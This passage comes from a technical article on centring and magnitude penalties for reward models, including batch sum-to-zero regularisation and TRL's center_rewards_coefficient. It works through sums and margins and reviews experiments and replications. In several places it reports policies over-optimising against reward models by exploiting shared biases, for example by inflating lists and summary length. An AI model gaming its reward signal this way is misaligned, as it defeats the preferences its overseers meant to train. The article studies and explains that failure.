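Their reinforcement-learning results follow the same pattern. On the Reddit task, with 3-billion-parameter reward models and the weakest KL penalty, the larger model gave an average score of 1.73 to policies trained against a single reward model, 2.21 to those trained against the median of five models that shared their pretraining, and 2.43 to those trained against the median of five that did not. With 220-million-parameter reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the score from −0.40 to −1.78 for single models and from −0.35 to −0.87 for the separately pretrained ensemble. The ensemble reduced over-optimisation but did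 not prevent it. The larger model had also been trained on the same preference data as the ensembles and probably shared some of their errors. Using a prompted PaLM 2 model to judge the responses instead revealed more over-optimisation.

The "herding" in the paper's title refers to the remaining failures, in which all the members of the ensemble rewarded the same habit. About 8% of the assistant responses in the preference data were lists, but after training against an ensemble about half of the policy's answers were. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post, while news summaries became shorter and dropped numbers. Centring could not have helped, because a bias towards lists raises the score of one response above another on the same prompt, which makes it part of the margin between them.

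### Where an offset matters and where it cancels

Offsets can do harm in several uses, including ensembles. Xu and colleagues give an example with two prompts, where the chosen and rejected responses score 101 and 100 on the first and 1 and 0 on the second. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold between 1 and 100 accepts both responses to the first prompt and rejects both to the second. Centring each pair gives scores of 0.5 and −0.5 on both prompts, so a threshold of zero separates chosen from rejected responses.

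They also prove a bound on the harm from such offsets. When the chosen response from one pair is matched with the rejected response from another, the Bradley-Terry loss on the new pair exceeds the ordinary loss, on average, by at most one sixteenth of the variance of the pair sum. The bound depends on how sums vary between prompts, so adding the same constant to every score does no harm here. A threshold fixed in advance is sensitive to both the variation and the constant.

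Offsets are harmless when the scores of two reward models are added, because they sum to another offset that shifts every response equally. They distort comparisons when the number of added scores varies between responses. For example, a process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning. If each step's score has an offset of 0.5, an answer with 20 steps gains 5 points over one with 10 steps simply because it has more steps.

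*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found signs of this kind of problem when it combined process scores with a reward for correct final answers. Without centring, the process scores systematically raised the reward of wrong answers. Average length grew from 1,157 to 1,274 tokens on AIME 2025 mathematics contest problems, but only from 958 to 976 on OlympiadBench problems. The method's centring depends on whether the final answer was right, so it removes more than a constant per prompt, and the result cannot be attributed to offsets alone.

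Fixed scores can also cause problems when the reward model's offset varies between prompts. If a developer gives every response that hits the length limit a score of −1, this penalises hitting the limit on a prompt where finished responses score around 2, but rewards it on a prompt where they score around −5. Subtracting a fixed amount from the reward model's score avoids this, because the prompt's offset then affects finished and unfinished responses equally.

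Some reinforcement-learning methods, including the PPO algorithm that Eisenstein and colleagues used, also train a critic, a second network that predicts the score a response will get. The policy learns from the difference between the actual and predicted scores. If scores start around 100 and the critic's predictions start near zero, every early response scores far above its prediction. The critic can learn the offset because it takes the prompt as input, but until then its errors add noise.

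*Reward Centering* shows how large the effect can be in tasks that continue indefinitely and give a reward at every step. Adding a constant to all rewards made standard methods perform much worse, while methods that subtracted the average reward were unaffected. This happens because a constant c adds c/(1 − γ) to every long-run value, or 100c at γ = 0.99, where γ is the discount factor (the weight of the next step's reward relative to the current one). The effect should be much milder for a chatbot, because its response ends and usually gets one score.

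Many current methods need no critic and compare responses to the same prompt instead. GRPO, for example, subtracts the average score of the group of responses sampled for that prompt. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this subtraction in its basic setup:

advantage of response i = score of response i − average score for the same prompt

A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. C(x) appears in both terms, so it cancels. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the average score of the other responses to the prompt, which also cancels C(x). For k responses, its advantages are k/(k − 1) times the ones above.

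The sample code in RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* subtracts the average score of a whole batch of prompts, which is not equivalent. The table shows the results of all three methods on a batch containing the four scores from the earlier example.

| Score | Minus batch average | Minus prompt average | Minus the other response's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 (first prompt) | 50.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 (first prompt) | 49.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
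| 1 (second prompt) | −49.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 (second prompt) | −50.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

With the batch average, training would make both responses to the first prompt more likely and both responses to the second less likely. These effects average out over many samples, because the probabilities of all the responses to a prompt must sum to 1. Until then, they far outweigh the effect of the small score difference that indicates which response is preferred. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation within the group, so the scores (10, −10) and (0.5, −0.5) produce the same advantages.

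A developer who uses best-of-n with one reward model, or GRPO with one score per response, therefore has little direct reason to centre the rewards. The case for centring is much stronger when a developer uses thresholds, flat scores or cautious ensembles.

### A library option

Most developers now encounter the penalty as a setting in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models. Rylan Schaeffer contributed the setting, center_rewards_coefficient, in pull request 1932. TRL multiplies the square of the sum of the two scores by this coefficient and adds the result to the loss. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* page lists the option as off by default and recommends a value of 0.01, which Eisenstein and colleagues used. Hugging Face also uses 0.01 in its *Paper Index*. The *Reward Modeling* page includes no measurements and refers readers to the pull request for reference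 results.

The same page mentions the older practice of subtracting a model's average score. This does not remove differences between prompts, but unlike the penalty, it cannot change the margins.

EasyDeL, another training library, has an option of the same name with a documented default of 0.1. A developer who moves from TRL to EasyDeL without changing any settings would so go from no centring to a coefficient ten times the 0.01 that Hugging Face recommends. At 0.1, a pair with scores 3 and 1 incurs a penalty of 1.6, compared with a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.13. Even at 0.01 the penalty is 0.16, so it can easily outweigh the preference signal early in training.

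*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) trained its reward model with a lower coefficient of 0.001 and combined the penalty with label smoothing, which treats each label as if it had a 5% chance of being wrong. Label smoothing gives the margin a finite optimum, here log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. The penalty anchors s and the smoothing limits d, so together they address both gaps in the Bradley-Terry loss.

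### Testing the penalty by itself

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, varied the penalty while looking for the best way to build a multimodal reward model, which scores responses to prompts with images as well as text. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, as the backbone and trained on about 200,000 preference pairs from existing datasets. As they raised the penalty's coefficient from 0 to 0.1, performance generally declined across their benchmarks. Dividing each score by the logarithm of the response's length also brought no improvement. The final BaseReward model, trained on 2.8 million pairs, uses the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

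This decision was sensible for their purpose. Their benchmarks measure ranking accuracy, which depends only on whether the preferred response to a prompt scores higher. A model with offsets of +50 and −50 on different prompts gets the same accuracy as a perfectly centred one with the same margins. Centring can therefore raise or lower accuracy only through side effects on the margins, so these benchmarks can detect harm from the penalty but can't measure its intended benefit.

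Zhang and colleagues later combined reward models by averaging their scores, which does not require a common zero. The plain average of two models trained without the penalty, built on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, scored 82.6 across three multimodal benchmarks, while the better of the two scored 81.0. This fits the three-model example, where the mean was immune to offsets. A median or minimum over many such models would have been a harder test.

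Xu and colleagues measured both sides while trying to predict the preferences of individual users, who had each labelled between a few dozen and 150 comparisons. To get more training data, they used scores to guess whether a given user would like single, unlabelled responses, then trained on the confident guesses. This method compares scores across prompts, and offsets distort that comparison. The table shows ranking accuracy, averaged over five runs, for users whose comparisons were used in the main training. The HelpSteer2 users are simulated from human ratings, while the Reddit users are real people with 150 labelled comparisons each.

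| Training | HelpSteer2 | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled comparisons only | 70.9% | 69.0% |
| With the penalty | 70.9% | 69.1% |
| With guessed labels | 66.5% | 62.5% |
| With both | 71.6% | 70.9% |

The penalty made almost no difference when training used only labelled comparisons. When training also included guessed labels, the penalty turned a loss of 4 to 7 points into a small gain. Two further settings showed the same pattern. The benefit was less uniform for new users, and was only 1.5 points in the HelpSteer2 setting shown here.

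In a separate experiment without guessed labels, they varied the strength of the penalty. They penalise the square of the pair's average score, which is s²/4, so their standard coefficient of 0.01 corresponds to η = 0.0025. At that strength, ranking accuracy changed by −0.02 points on HelpSteer2 and 0.00 on Reddit, both well within the margin of error, and the Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs fell slightly. The loss on pairs matched across prompts improved in all 70 comparisons (seven strengths, five seeds and two datasets). At η = 0.25, however, the ordinary held-out loss was worse by 0.07 on HelpSteer2 and 0.08 on Reddit.

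Differences in penalty strength and in the networks help reconcile these results with BaseReward. The top of the BaseReward range, 0.1, is 40 times the strength that Xu and colleagues normally used, and closer to the level at which they too saw pairwise predictions get worse. Xu and colleagues also trained only a small linear head on frozen hidden states, so the penalty could not alter the backbone. On present evidence, a weak penalty probably has little effect on accuracy and a strong one reduces it somewhat, but a coefficient tuned on one network may not be safe for another.

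The gains across prompts also deserve some caution. Xu and colleagues count a cross-prompt comparison as correct when a chosen response outscores a rejected response to a different prompt, although people never compared the two. If one prompt has two excellent responses and another has two poor ones, the rejected response to the first may well be better than the chosen response to the second, and a centred model would be counted as correct for scoring the worse response higher. A more direct measure, the precision of the most confident predictions, rose by 2.2 points on HelpSteer2 but showed no clear change on Reddit. Neither ablation trained policies against centred and uncentred versions of the same reward model, so neither measures the effect of centring on policy over-optimisation.

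## Penalising the batch sum: the 2025 BSR experiments

Hong and colleagues trained policies against reward models with and without a centring penalty. Their penalty, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation (BSR), pushes the scores in each training batch to sum to zero, so a single pair's scores can be far from zero if other pairs balance them. They designed BSR to reduce reward-model overfitting, which they attribute to the lengths of the network's hidden states. They tested it on reward models of up to 3 billion parameters and of 8 billion parameters, and trained policies against two of the smaller ones.

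### The hidden-state-norm hypothesis

Hong and colleagues use a linear head without the constant b, so a score is simply the dot product w · h. Any dot product equals the lengths of the two vectors multiplied by the cosine of the angle θ between them:

r = |w| × |h| × cos θ

A margin can therefore grow because w gets longer, because the hidden states get longer, or because their angles to w change.

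The norm (length) of w hardly changes during training. Its H entries start as random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/(H + 1), so its expected squared norm is H/(H + 1), which is 0.9995 for Llama-3.2-1B, where H is 2,048. One pass over 51,200 pairs in batches of 128 takes 400 steps, and an Adam-type optimiser moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step. The learning rate for this model started at 0.000005 and fell linearly to zero, so the norm of w could change by only about 0.05 even if every step pushed in the same direction.

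Larger margins must then come mostly from the hidden states. Suppose |w| = 1, both hidden states have a norm of 10, and their cosines with w are 0.3 and 0.2. The scores are 3 and 2, and the predicted preference is 73%. Doubling both norms gives scores of 6 and 4 and a predicted preference of 88%, although the network has learned nothing new about which response is better. Unequal norms can produce a margin even when the cosines are equal. If both cosines are 0.2, norms of 20 and 10 give scores of 4 and 2.

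Hong and colleagues argue that Bradley-Terry training makes hidden-state norms grow and spread out, and that this dispersion is the main source of overfitting. They draw on earlier research on classifiers, in which large outputs make a network overconfident. In a reward model, an unfamiliar kind of response may have an unusually large or small hidden-state norm for reasons unrelated to its quality, which would make its score wrong. Their measurements are limited but consistent with this account. The average norm in plain Bradley-Terry models shifted on unseen data, while the norms in BSR models were less dispersed and stayed stable.

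### What the penalty pulls on

A batch of B pairs contains 2B scores. Call their average m. The BSR loss is

loss = average Bradley-Terry loss + λm²

with λ = 0.001 in most of the experiments. Each score r contributes r/(2B) to m, so the slope of m² with respect to any one score is

2m × 1/(2B) = m/B

This slope is the same for every score in the batch. If m is positive, the penalty pulls the highest and lowest scores down equally hard.

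The May 2025 preprint prints a different gradient, in which the pull on each score is proportional to that score. Such a gradient belongs to another penalty, the average of the squared scores, which does pull hardest on extreme scores. The two penalties are related by

average squared score = m² + variance of the scores

The variance is the part that measures dispersion, and BSR leaves it out. Three batches of two pairs each show the consequences.

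| Batch (chosen, rejected) | Average m | BSR penalty m² | Pull on each score | Average squared score | Average squared pair sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, −10) and (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.5 | 0 |
| (51, 50) and (−50, −51) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,550.5 | 10,201 |
| (101, 100) and (1, 0) | 50.5 | 2,550.25 | 25.25 | 5,050.5 | 20,201 |

In the first batch, BSR does not penalise the margin of 20. In the second, it also does not penalise two large offsets, because they have opposite signs and cancel. In the third, it pulls all four scores down by the same amount, including the one that is already zero. If training could adjust the scores directly, they would end up at 50.5, 49.5, −49.5 and −50.5, and the gap between the two prompts would not change.

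Training software normally derives gradients from the loss itself, so a wrong formula in print need not have affected the experiments, but it does matter for the explanation. Hong and colleagues still describe BSR in the published abstract as constraining rewards with abnormally large magnitudes, although m² constrains such rewards only when they do not cancel out.

As with the pair-sum penalty, shared parameters complicate matters. Let h̄ be the average hidden state in the batch, so that m = w · h̄. One gradient step of size α on the penalty changes w by −2αλm h̄, and the margin of any pair then changes by

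−2αλm × h̄ · (h_c − h_r)

where h_c and h_r are the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. Margins therefore do move, by an amount that depends on which response lies further along the direction of the batch average. The head that Hong and colleagues describe has no constant b to absorb a shared offset, so the network has to change w or the hidden states.

The penalty's pull is weak at λ = 0.001. When the average score is 10, its slope for each score is 0.01/B, compared with 0.27/B for the Bradley-Terry loss on a pair with a margin of 1. The penalty's effect on a shared offset still accumulates, because it pulls all 2B scores in the same direction, while the Bradley-Terry loss pushes the two scores in each pair apart by equal amounts that cancel.

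### From a single pair to a batch

BSR and the pair-sum penalty turn out to be two ends of the same scale. Let a = s/2 be the average of the two scores in a pair, and suppose that over the whole dataset a has mean μ and variance v. In a random batch, m is the average of B independent draws of a, so it has mean μ and variance v/B. The expected square of any quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, which gives

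expected BSR penalty = μ² + v/B

With B = 1, the penalty on a pair is a², or s²/4, so BSR is the pair-sum penalty with η = λ/4. As B grows, the second term shrinks and the penalty depends increasingly on the overall average alone. The formula does not include margins for any batch size.

At the usual settings, the pair-sum penalty (η = 0.01) has an expected value of 0.04μ² + 0.04v, and BSR (λ = 0.001, B = 128) has an expected value of 0.001μ² + 0.0000078v. BSR is therefore 40 times weaker against an offset that all prompts share and about 5,000 times weaker against offsets that differ between prompts. A developer who wants to use one threshold for all prompts, or take the median of several reward models, needs to remove the offsets that differ between prompts, and BSR at these settings would do little to reduce them.

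B is the number of pairs over which the software takes the average, which can be smaller than the batch size a paper reports. In distributed training, each processor commonly computes the loss on its own share of the batch, and the processors then average their gradients. If 16 processors handled eight pairs each, the second term would be v/8 instead of v/128. The preprint gives a global batch of 128 but does not specify where the software computes the average. Two teams could therefore both report λ = 0.001 and a batch of 128 while one penalises differences between prompts 16 times as strongly as the other.

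### Less dispersed norms with unchanged margins

BSR does not penalise the dispersion of scores, but it can still reduce the dispersion of hidden-state norms. Geometry alone is enough. With |w| = 1, the score r is the part of the hidden state that lies along w. If p is the length of the remaining part, at right angles to w, then

|h|² = r² + p²

If two responses score 12 and 8, with p = 3 for both, their hidden states have norms of 12.4 and 8.5. Moving both hidden states along w until the scores are 2 and −2 reduces both norms to 3.6, but the margin is still 4 and the model still predicts a preference of 98%.

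The fall in norm dispersion that Hong and colleagues measured could therefore have occurred even if BSR only moved the zero point. It does not establish that the penalty reduced extreme scores, or that less dispersed norms caused any improvement that followed. Another possibility is that BSR restrains the growth of all scores, as the pair-sum penalty can when sums and margins grow together. Margins should then shrink along with the norms, and a later replication measured whether they do.

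### Four tests of generalisation

For the main experiments, Hong and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold model. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four responses per prompt from a pool of 17 language models, and removed duplicates. For each of 51,200 prompts they drew two of the four responses at random, let ArmoRM decide which was better, and trained on the resulting pair. They then tested the reward models on four kinds of data:

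- the training prompts, with the two responses left over;
- new prompts, with responses from the same pool of models;
- the training prompts, with responses from four language models outside the pool;
- new prompts, with responses from those same four outside models.

The outside models were Gemma-2-2B, OLMo-2-7B, SmolLM2-1.7B and a Mistral model. Hong and colleagues chose them from different families because Llama-2 and its derivatives dominate the original pool. They define a reward model as over-optimised, or overfitted, when its accuracy rises on the first kind of data while its performance falls on the others.

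The first test uses ranking accuracy. The other three use Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so without ties the ranking accuracy is (1 + τ)/2. All results in the table are given as ranking accuracy, with the Bradley-Terry figure first and the BSR figure second.

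| Reward model | Training prompts, same pool | New prompts, same pool | Training prompts, outside models | New prompts, outside models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1B | 81.3% → 81.3% | 80.8% → 81.0% | 75.6% → 76.2% | 75.3% → 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 84.2% → 84.2% | 84.2% → 84.2% | 78.0% → 78.1% | 77.8% → 77.9% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 84.8% → 84.9% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 81.0% → 82.0% | 80.5% → 81.5% |
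| Qwen2.5, 3B | 85.0% → 85.4% | 85.3% → 86.0% | 79.6% → 80.0% | 79.4% → 80.5% |

BSR did better than the plain loss in 15 of the 16 comparisons and was behind by 0.02 points in the other. Such consistency is unlikely to be chance, but the largest gain is 1.2 points, and no gain for the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reaches 0.1. Hong and colleagues trained reward models with four different seeds, but their full table omits the spread between seeds, so it is unclear which of the smaller differences would recur in another set of runs. They note that the advantage grows with model size within each family, but two sizes per family are only weak evidence of a trend.

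The plain Bradley-Terry models ranked responses to new prompts about as well as fresh responses to the prompts they had trained on. But on new prompts, they were 3.5 to 6.3 points less accurate when the responses came from outside models. BSR did not reliably reduce this loss, which fell by about half a point or less for Llama 1B and Qwen 3B and rose very slightly for the other two. At 3 billion parameters, BSR mostly raised accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar sources alike. This is a useful improvement, but not quite the protection against unfamiliar responses that the hypothesis implies. Hong and colleagues conclude that preference datasets should include responses from many different language models. Judging by these results, a wider pool could help more than BSR.

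### What the other training losses reveal

Hong and colleagues also trained reward models with three other losses, which bear more directly on the hypothesis than BSR does.

The first is a hinge loss, which drops to zero once the margin reaches a fixed threshold, so training no longer pushes the margin wider. If oversized margins were the main cause of overfitting, a hinge loss should help at least as much as BSR, because it limits margins directly. It beat the plain Bradley-Terry loss in five of the 16 comparisons, all with Llama models, and did worse in all eight comparisons with Qwen models. Hong and colleagues take the five wins as support for their account. The eight Qwen results deserve equal weight, although the hinge loss also treats pairs below the threshold differently from the Bradley-Terry loss, which may have hurt its performance.

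Normalisation, the second alternative, removes the hidden-state norm from the score so that its dispersion has no effect. It was the worst method in all 16 comparisons and lost up to 5.5 points. The norm evidently carries information about quality that reward modelling requires. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that softly restraining norms works better than removing them. That is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that dispersion is itself harmful, because some of the dispersion must reflect quality.

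The DR loss adds terms that separately push chosen scores up and rejected scores down. It came fourth of the five methods every time. This result fits the hypothesis best, since pushing scores outwards should lengthen hidden states, though Hong and colleagues expect the extra dispersion on theoretical grounds. The result also counts against the simpler explanation that BSR improves accuracy just by fixing the zero point. DR discourages offsets too, because it penalises pairs in which both scores are high or both are low, yet it made ranking worse.

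### Training policies against both reward models

For the second stage, Hong and colleagues used RLOO to train two policies from the same fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B model. One policy learned from the plain Qwen2.5-3B reward model and the other from the BSR version. Each policy drew two responses per prompt and trained for five passes over the prompts with a KL coefficient of 0.05.

Both policies kept raising the score they were trained on. The BSR policy's gold score, measured by ArmoRM, also kept rising, while that of the policy trained on the plain reward model stalled in the second half of training. A rising proxy score with a flat gold score is a mild form of policy over-optimisation, which BSR appears to have delayed or avoided. The effect is modest, since the gold scores plotted for that half lie between about 0.85 and 1 on a normalised scale. Early in training, the plain reward model's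 policy jumped to a KL divergence of around 7.5 while it first learned to raise its score, whereas under BSR the score rose steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point.

Centring alone cannot have produced these differences, because offsets cancel in RLOO. The BSR reward model's margins must also have differed in their order, relative sizes or overall scale. Scale matters because smaller margins act like a stronger KL penalty. But it probably doesn't explain all of the differences, because the average score rose by similar amounts with both models, from roughly 1 to 3 with the plain reward model and from roughly −0.75 to 1 with BSR.

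Hong and colleagues suggest that the plain reward model gives a poor signal for high-scoring responses, whose hidden states tend to have large norms, but the experiment does not isolate that cause. They plot the gold score against training steps, while Gao and colleagues had plotted it against distance from the starting policy. Two policies at the same step may be at different distances from the start, so part of the gap in gold score could reflect how fast each policy moved. The comparison would be much more informative if repeated with several seeds and rescaled scores.

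### The 8-billion-parameter models

The final stage used Llama-3.1-8B and the Skywork preference dataset, for which no gold model exists. Hong and colleagues trained reward models with three values of λ. For λ = 0 they used the dataset developers' official checkpoint, so the baseline may differ from the BSR models in training details other than the penalty.

The 2025 BSR experiments measured ranking accuracy on RM-Bench, which pairs correct and flawed responses written in plainer or more elaborate styles. The better response has the more elaborate style in "easy" pairs and the plainer style in "hard" pairs, while in "normal" pairs the styles match.

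| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (existing checkpoint) | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% | 40.6 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% | 39.5 |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% | 32.9 |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% | 26.2 |

At λ = 0.01, hard accuracy is 7.9 points above the baseline and easy accuracy is 6.5 points below it, while overall accuracy barely changes. The same trend appears across the three models that Hong and colleagues trained themselves, so the existing checkpoint is not responsible for it. The trend does not come from a single subject either, since between the baseline and λ = 0.01, accuracy on chat, code and safety changes by less than one point and accuracy on mathematics falls by two.

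Hard accuracy probably rose because style now sways the reward model's score less. A model indifferent to style would do equally well on all three kinds of pair, and the gap between easy and hard pairs shrank from 40.6 points to 26.2. Hong and colleagues instead attribute the rise to a better grasp of subtle differences between responses. If the model had become better at recognising quality, however, accuracy should also have risen on normal pairs, where style gives no help, and there it fell by 1.5 points.

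A weaker preference for style can still be valuable. In RM-Bench, hard accuracy correlates most strongly with the performance of policies trained against a reward model, and easy accuracy barely correlates with it. But it is not obvious why penalising the average score should weaken the preference for style. A uniform shift in scores cannot reorder two responses, so the penalty must act through its side effects on w and the backbone. If the hidden states of elaborate and plain responses differ systematically in their component along the average hidden state, the penalty would change the margins between them, but Hong and colleagues did not test this.

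**Effective rank.** The same models provide another kind of evidence for overfitting. Effective rank measures how many directions a set of hidden states really uses. Stack the hidden states into a matrix, compute its singular values, which measure how far the data extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and divide each by their total to get shares p_j. Then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_j log p_j)

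Three equal singular values give an effective rank of 3, while values of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.9.

| Reward model | Training data | RM-Bench | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing checkpoint | 23.34 | 33.76 | +10.42 |
| BSR | 33.45 | 33.59 | +0.14 |

Hong and colleagues conclude that the plain model compressed its training data into few directions and had not learned to represent what lies outside them. The gap is striking, but it appears only on the training data. On RM-Bench, the two models use almost the same number of directions and have the same overall accuracy. This comparison also lacks a λ = 0 model from the same training run. A longer training run or a different learning rate could also make a network compress its training data more tightly, so the difference may be partly due to the developers' training recipe.

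**AlpacaEval.** To test practical value, Hong and colleagues trained two more policies with RLOO, one against the existing checkpoint and one against the BSR model with λ = 0.001. They chose this coefficient over 0.01 as a compromise between hard and easy pairs. AlpacaEval 2.0 measured how often GPT-4 rated each policy's answers above a reference model's, correcting for GPT-4's bias toward longer answers.

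| Policy | Average length | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2,247 | 2.59% |
| Trained against the existing checkpoint | 2,180 | 8.41% |
| Trained against the BSR model | 1,337 | 9.02% |

The abstract's "7% increase in win rate" is the relative change from 8.41% to 9.02%, a difference of 0.61 percentage points. If each of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts counted as a plain win or loss, a 9% win rate would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so the two reward models produced policies that performed about equally well. Reinforcement learning itself accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the starting policy.

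The BSR policy's answers were 40% shorter than the starting policy's and 39% shorter than those of the policy trained against the existing checkpoint, a difference too large to dismiss as noise. The BSR model must have favoured shorter answers, which fits its weaker preference for elaborate style on RM-Bench. Its smaller score scale does not explain the fall in length. In the training logs, the average score rose from around −1 to 1 under the BSR model and from around −11 to −5 under the existing checkpoint, so the KL penalty probably had a stronger effect on the BSR policy. A stronger KL effect should have kept its answers close to their original length.

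It is less clear whether the penalty caused the improvement, because the policies were trained against reward models with different training histories. The sweep makes this plausible, because the model with λ = 0.0001 behaved much like the existing checkpoint, which suggests that the recipes were not very different, and each increase in λ then reduced the influence of style. Training a policy against that λ = 0.0001 model, or against a newly trained λ = 0 model, would have tested this directly. BSR did achieve its literal aim, since its logged scores on the policy's responses stayed near zero while the checkpoint's were far below zero.

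### Independent tests

Two other teams have included BSR as a baseline while studying different methods, and neither found a change in accuracy.

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 80,000 pairs and measured ranking accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for reward models. Average accuracy was 72.25% with the plain loss and 72.23% with BSR. Accuracy rose by about 1 point on safety, fell by about 1 point on reasoning, and did not change in the two chat categories. When they compared their own method with the plain loss over five seeds, the average had an error of about 0.6 points, so a difference of 0.02 points is too small to distinguish from noise. Xie and colleagues, like BSR's inventors, describe BSR as suppressing extreme rewards globally. Their formula for the score also includes the constant b, which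 would let a network satisfy the penalty without changing any margin.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide the more informative test in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, because they report the size of the margins as well as the accuracy. They trained DeBERTa-v3-base, a much smaller language model, on 99,926 pairs with three seeds per method, and evaluated it on 22,561 pairs with new prompts. Their penalty is 0.001 × B × m², where B is the local batch size of 16, so its expected value is 0.016μ² + 0.001v. This penalty is considerably stronger than the original formula with B = 128, especially against offsets that differ between prompts.

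| Seed | Accuracy, plain loss | Accuracy, BSR | Average absolute margin, plain loss | Average absolute margin, BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 74.32% | 74.56% | 1.446 | 1.392 |
| 17 | 74.88% | 74.72% | 1.568 | 1.472 |
| 29 | 74.55% | 74.51% | 1.456 | 1.411 |

Accuracy averages 74.6% for both methods. These results are consistent with the original experiments, which also found small or negligible gains in the smaller models and no change in overall accuracy at 8 billion parameters. Neither team tested responses from unfamiliar language models, separated style from quality or trained a policy against a BSR reward model, so the most interesting original findings have not yet been replicated.

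The margins shrink with every seed, as expected if BSR restrains the growth of scores through shared parameters. But the average reduction is only 4%, from 1.49 to 1.43, and at those margins the predicted preference falls from 81.6% to 80.6%. Lin and colleagues report averages, so the effect on a few extreme pairs could be larger.

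## Penalising the size of individual scores: squared penalties and barriers

BSR penalises only the average score in a batch, so large scores of opposite sign can cancel out and go unpenalised. A magnitude penalty applies to each score separately and therefore acts on the margin as well as the offset. The simplest version adds the squares of a pair's two scores to the Bradley-Terry loss.

### Where the margin stops growing

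Take one pair that labellers always judge the same way. The penalised loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(d) + λ(r_chosen² + r_rejected²)

The sum of squares equals (s² + d²)/2, so the slopes are

slope with respect to s: λs

slope with respect to d: λd − sigmoid(−d)

The loss is lowest where both slopes are zero, which requires s = 0 and sigmoid(−d) = λd. As d increases from zero, sigmoid(−d) falls from 0.5 towards zero while λd rises from zero, so the two are equal at exactly one value of d.

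| λ | Margin d | Scores | Predicted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 2.62, −2.62 | 99.5% |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 1.68, −1.68 | 96.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.82, −0.82 | 83.7% |

If training could adjust the scores directly, then with λ = 0.01 the pairs (101, 100) and (10, −10) would both move to (1.68, −1.68). The first pair would lose its offset and its margin would grow from 1 to 3.36, while the second pair's margin would shrink from 20 to 3.36.

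Each tenfold increase in λ lowers the margin by less than 2, but the implied odds drop from 190 to 1 to 29 to 1 and then to 5 to 1. These odds come from λ and say nothing about how clear the preference was. (Noisy labels call for smaller margins to begin with, and the penalty can then leave the model underconfident.)

The solution is exact only when every score can vary independently. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a method for training software-writing agents, comes close to this case. It compares an agent's attempts at a task in pairs and fits one Bradley-Terry score to each attempt, with a squared penalty. The penalty prevents an attempt that wins every comparison from receiving an infinite score. The method also re-centres the scores after every iteration. They would average zero at the exact minimum anyway, because adding the same constant to every score changes no comparison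 and the sum of squares is smallest when the mean is zero.

### Two pairs that share weights

The optimal margin for an isolated pair is positive at every λ, so a stronger penalty brings the two scores closer together but never reverses them. A network cannot treat each pair in isolation. Consider a linear head with two weights and no constant, r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, and two training pairs:

- pair A has hidden states (5, 1) for the chosen response and (5, −1) for the rejected one;
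- pair B has (6, −0.5) for the chosen response and (4, 0.5) for the rejected one.

The margins are 2w₂ for A and 2w₁ − w₂ for B, so many choices of weights rank both pairs correctly. But all four responses have a large first entry, and any use of w₁ therefore adds 10w₁ to the sum of each pair. The penalty makes this expensive. Minimising the total loss over both pairs gives these margins:

| λ | Margin of A | Margin of B |
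|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| 0.01 | 1.22 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | −0.20 |

When λ is above about 0.02, the head ranks B's responses in the wrong order. The penalty on score size has shrunk w₁, the only weight that favours B's chosen response, to a small fraction of its original value.

In this example, adding a constant b = −5w₁ to the head cancels the shared part, and both pairs then reach the margins of an isolated pair. But one constant cannot cancel offsets that differ between prompts, so keeping scores small in a real network may still conflict with ordering them correctly.

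Other penalties on a reward model's outputs show a similar pattern. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tested three terms that make the scores at successive tokens of a response more consistent, using Llama 3.1 8B. A coefficient of 0.001 on one term lowered ranking accuracy only from 92.6% to 92.5%, but too large a coefficient on any of the three reduced accuracy substantially. The final models combine all three terms with small coefficients.

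### Safe RLHF's squared penalty

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used the squared penalty in a system that separates helpfulness from harm. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harm. A reward model learned the helpfulness rankings, a cost model learned the harm rankings, and the policy maximised reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. Both preference models started from LLaMA-7B.

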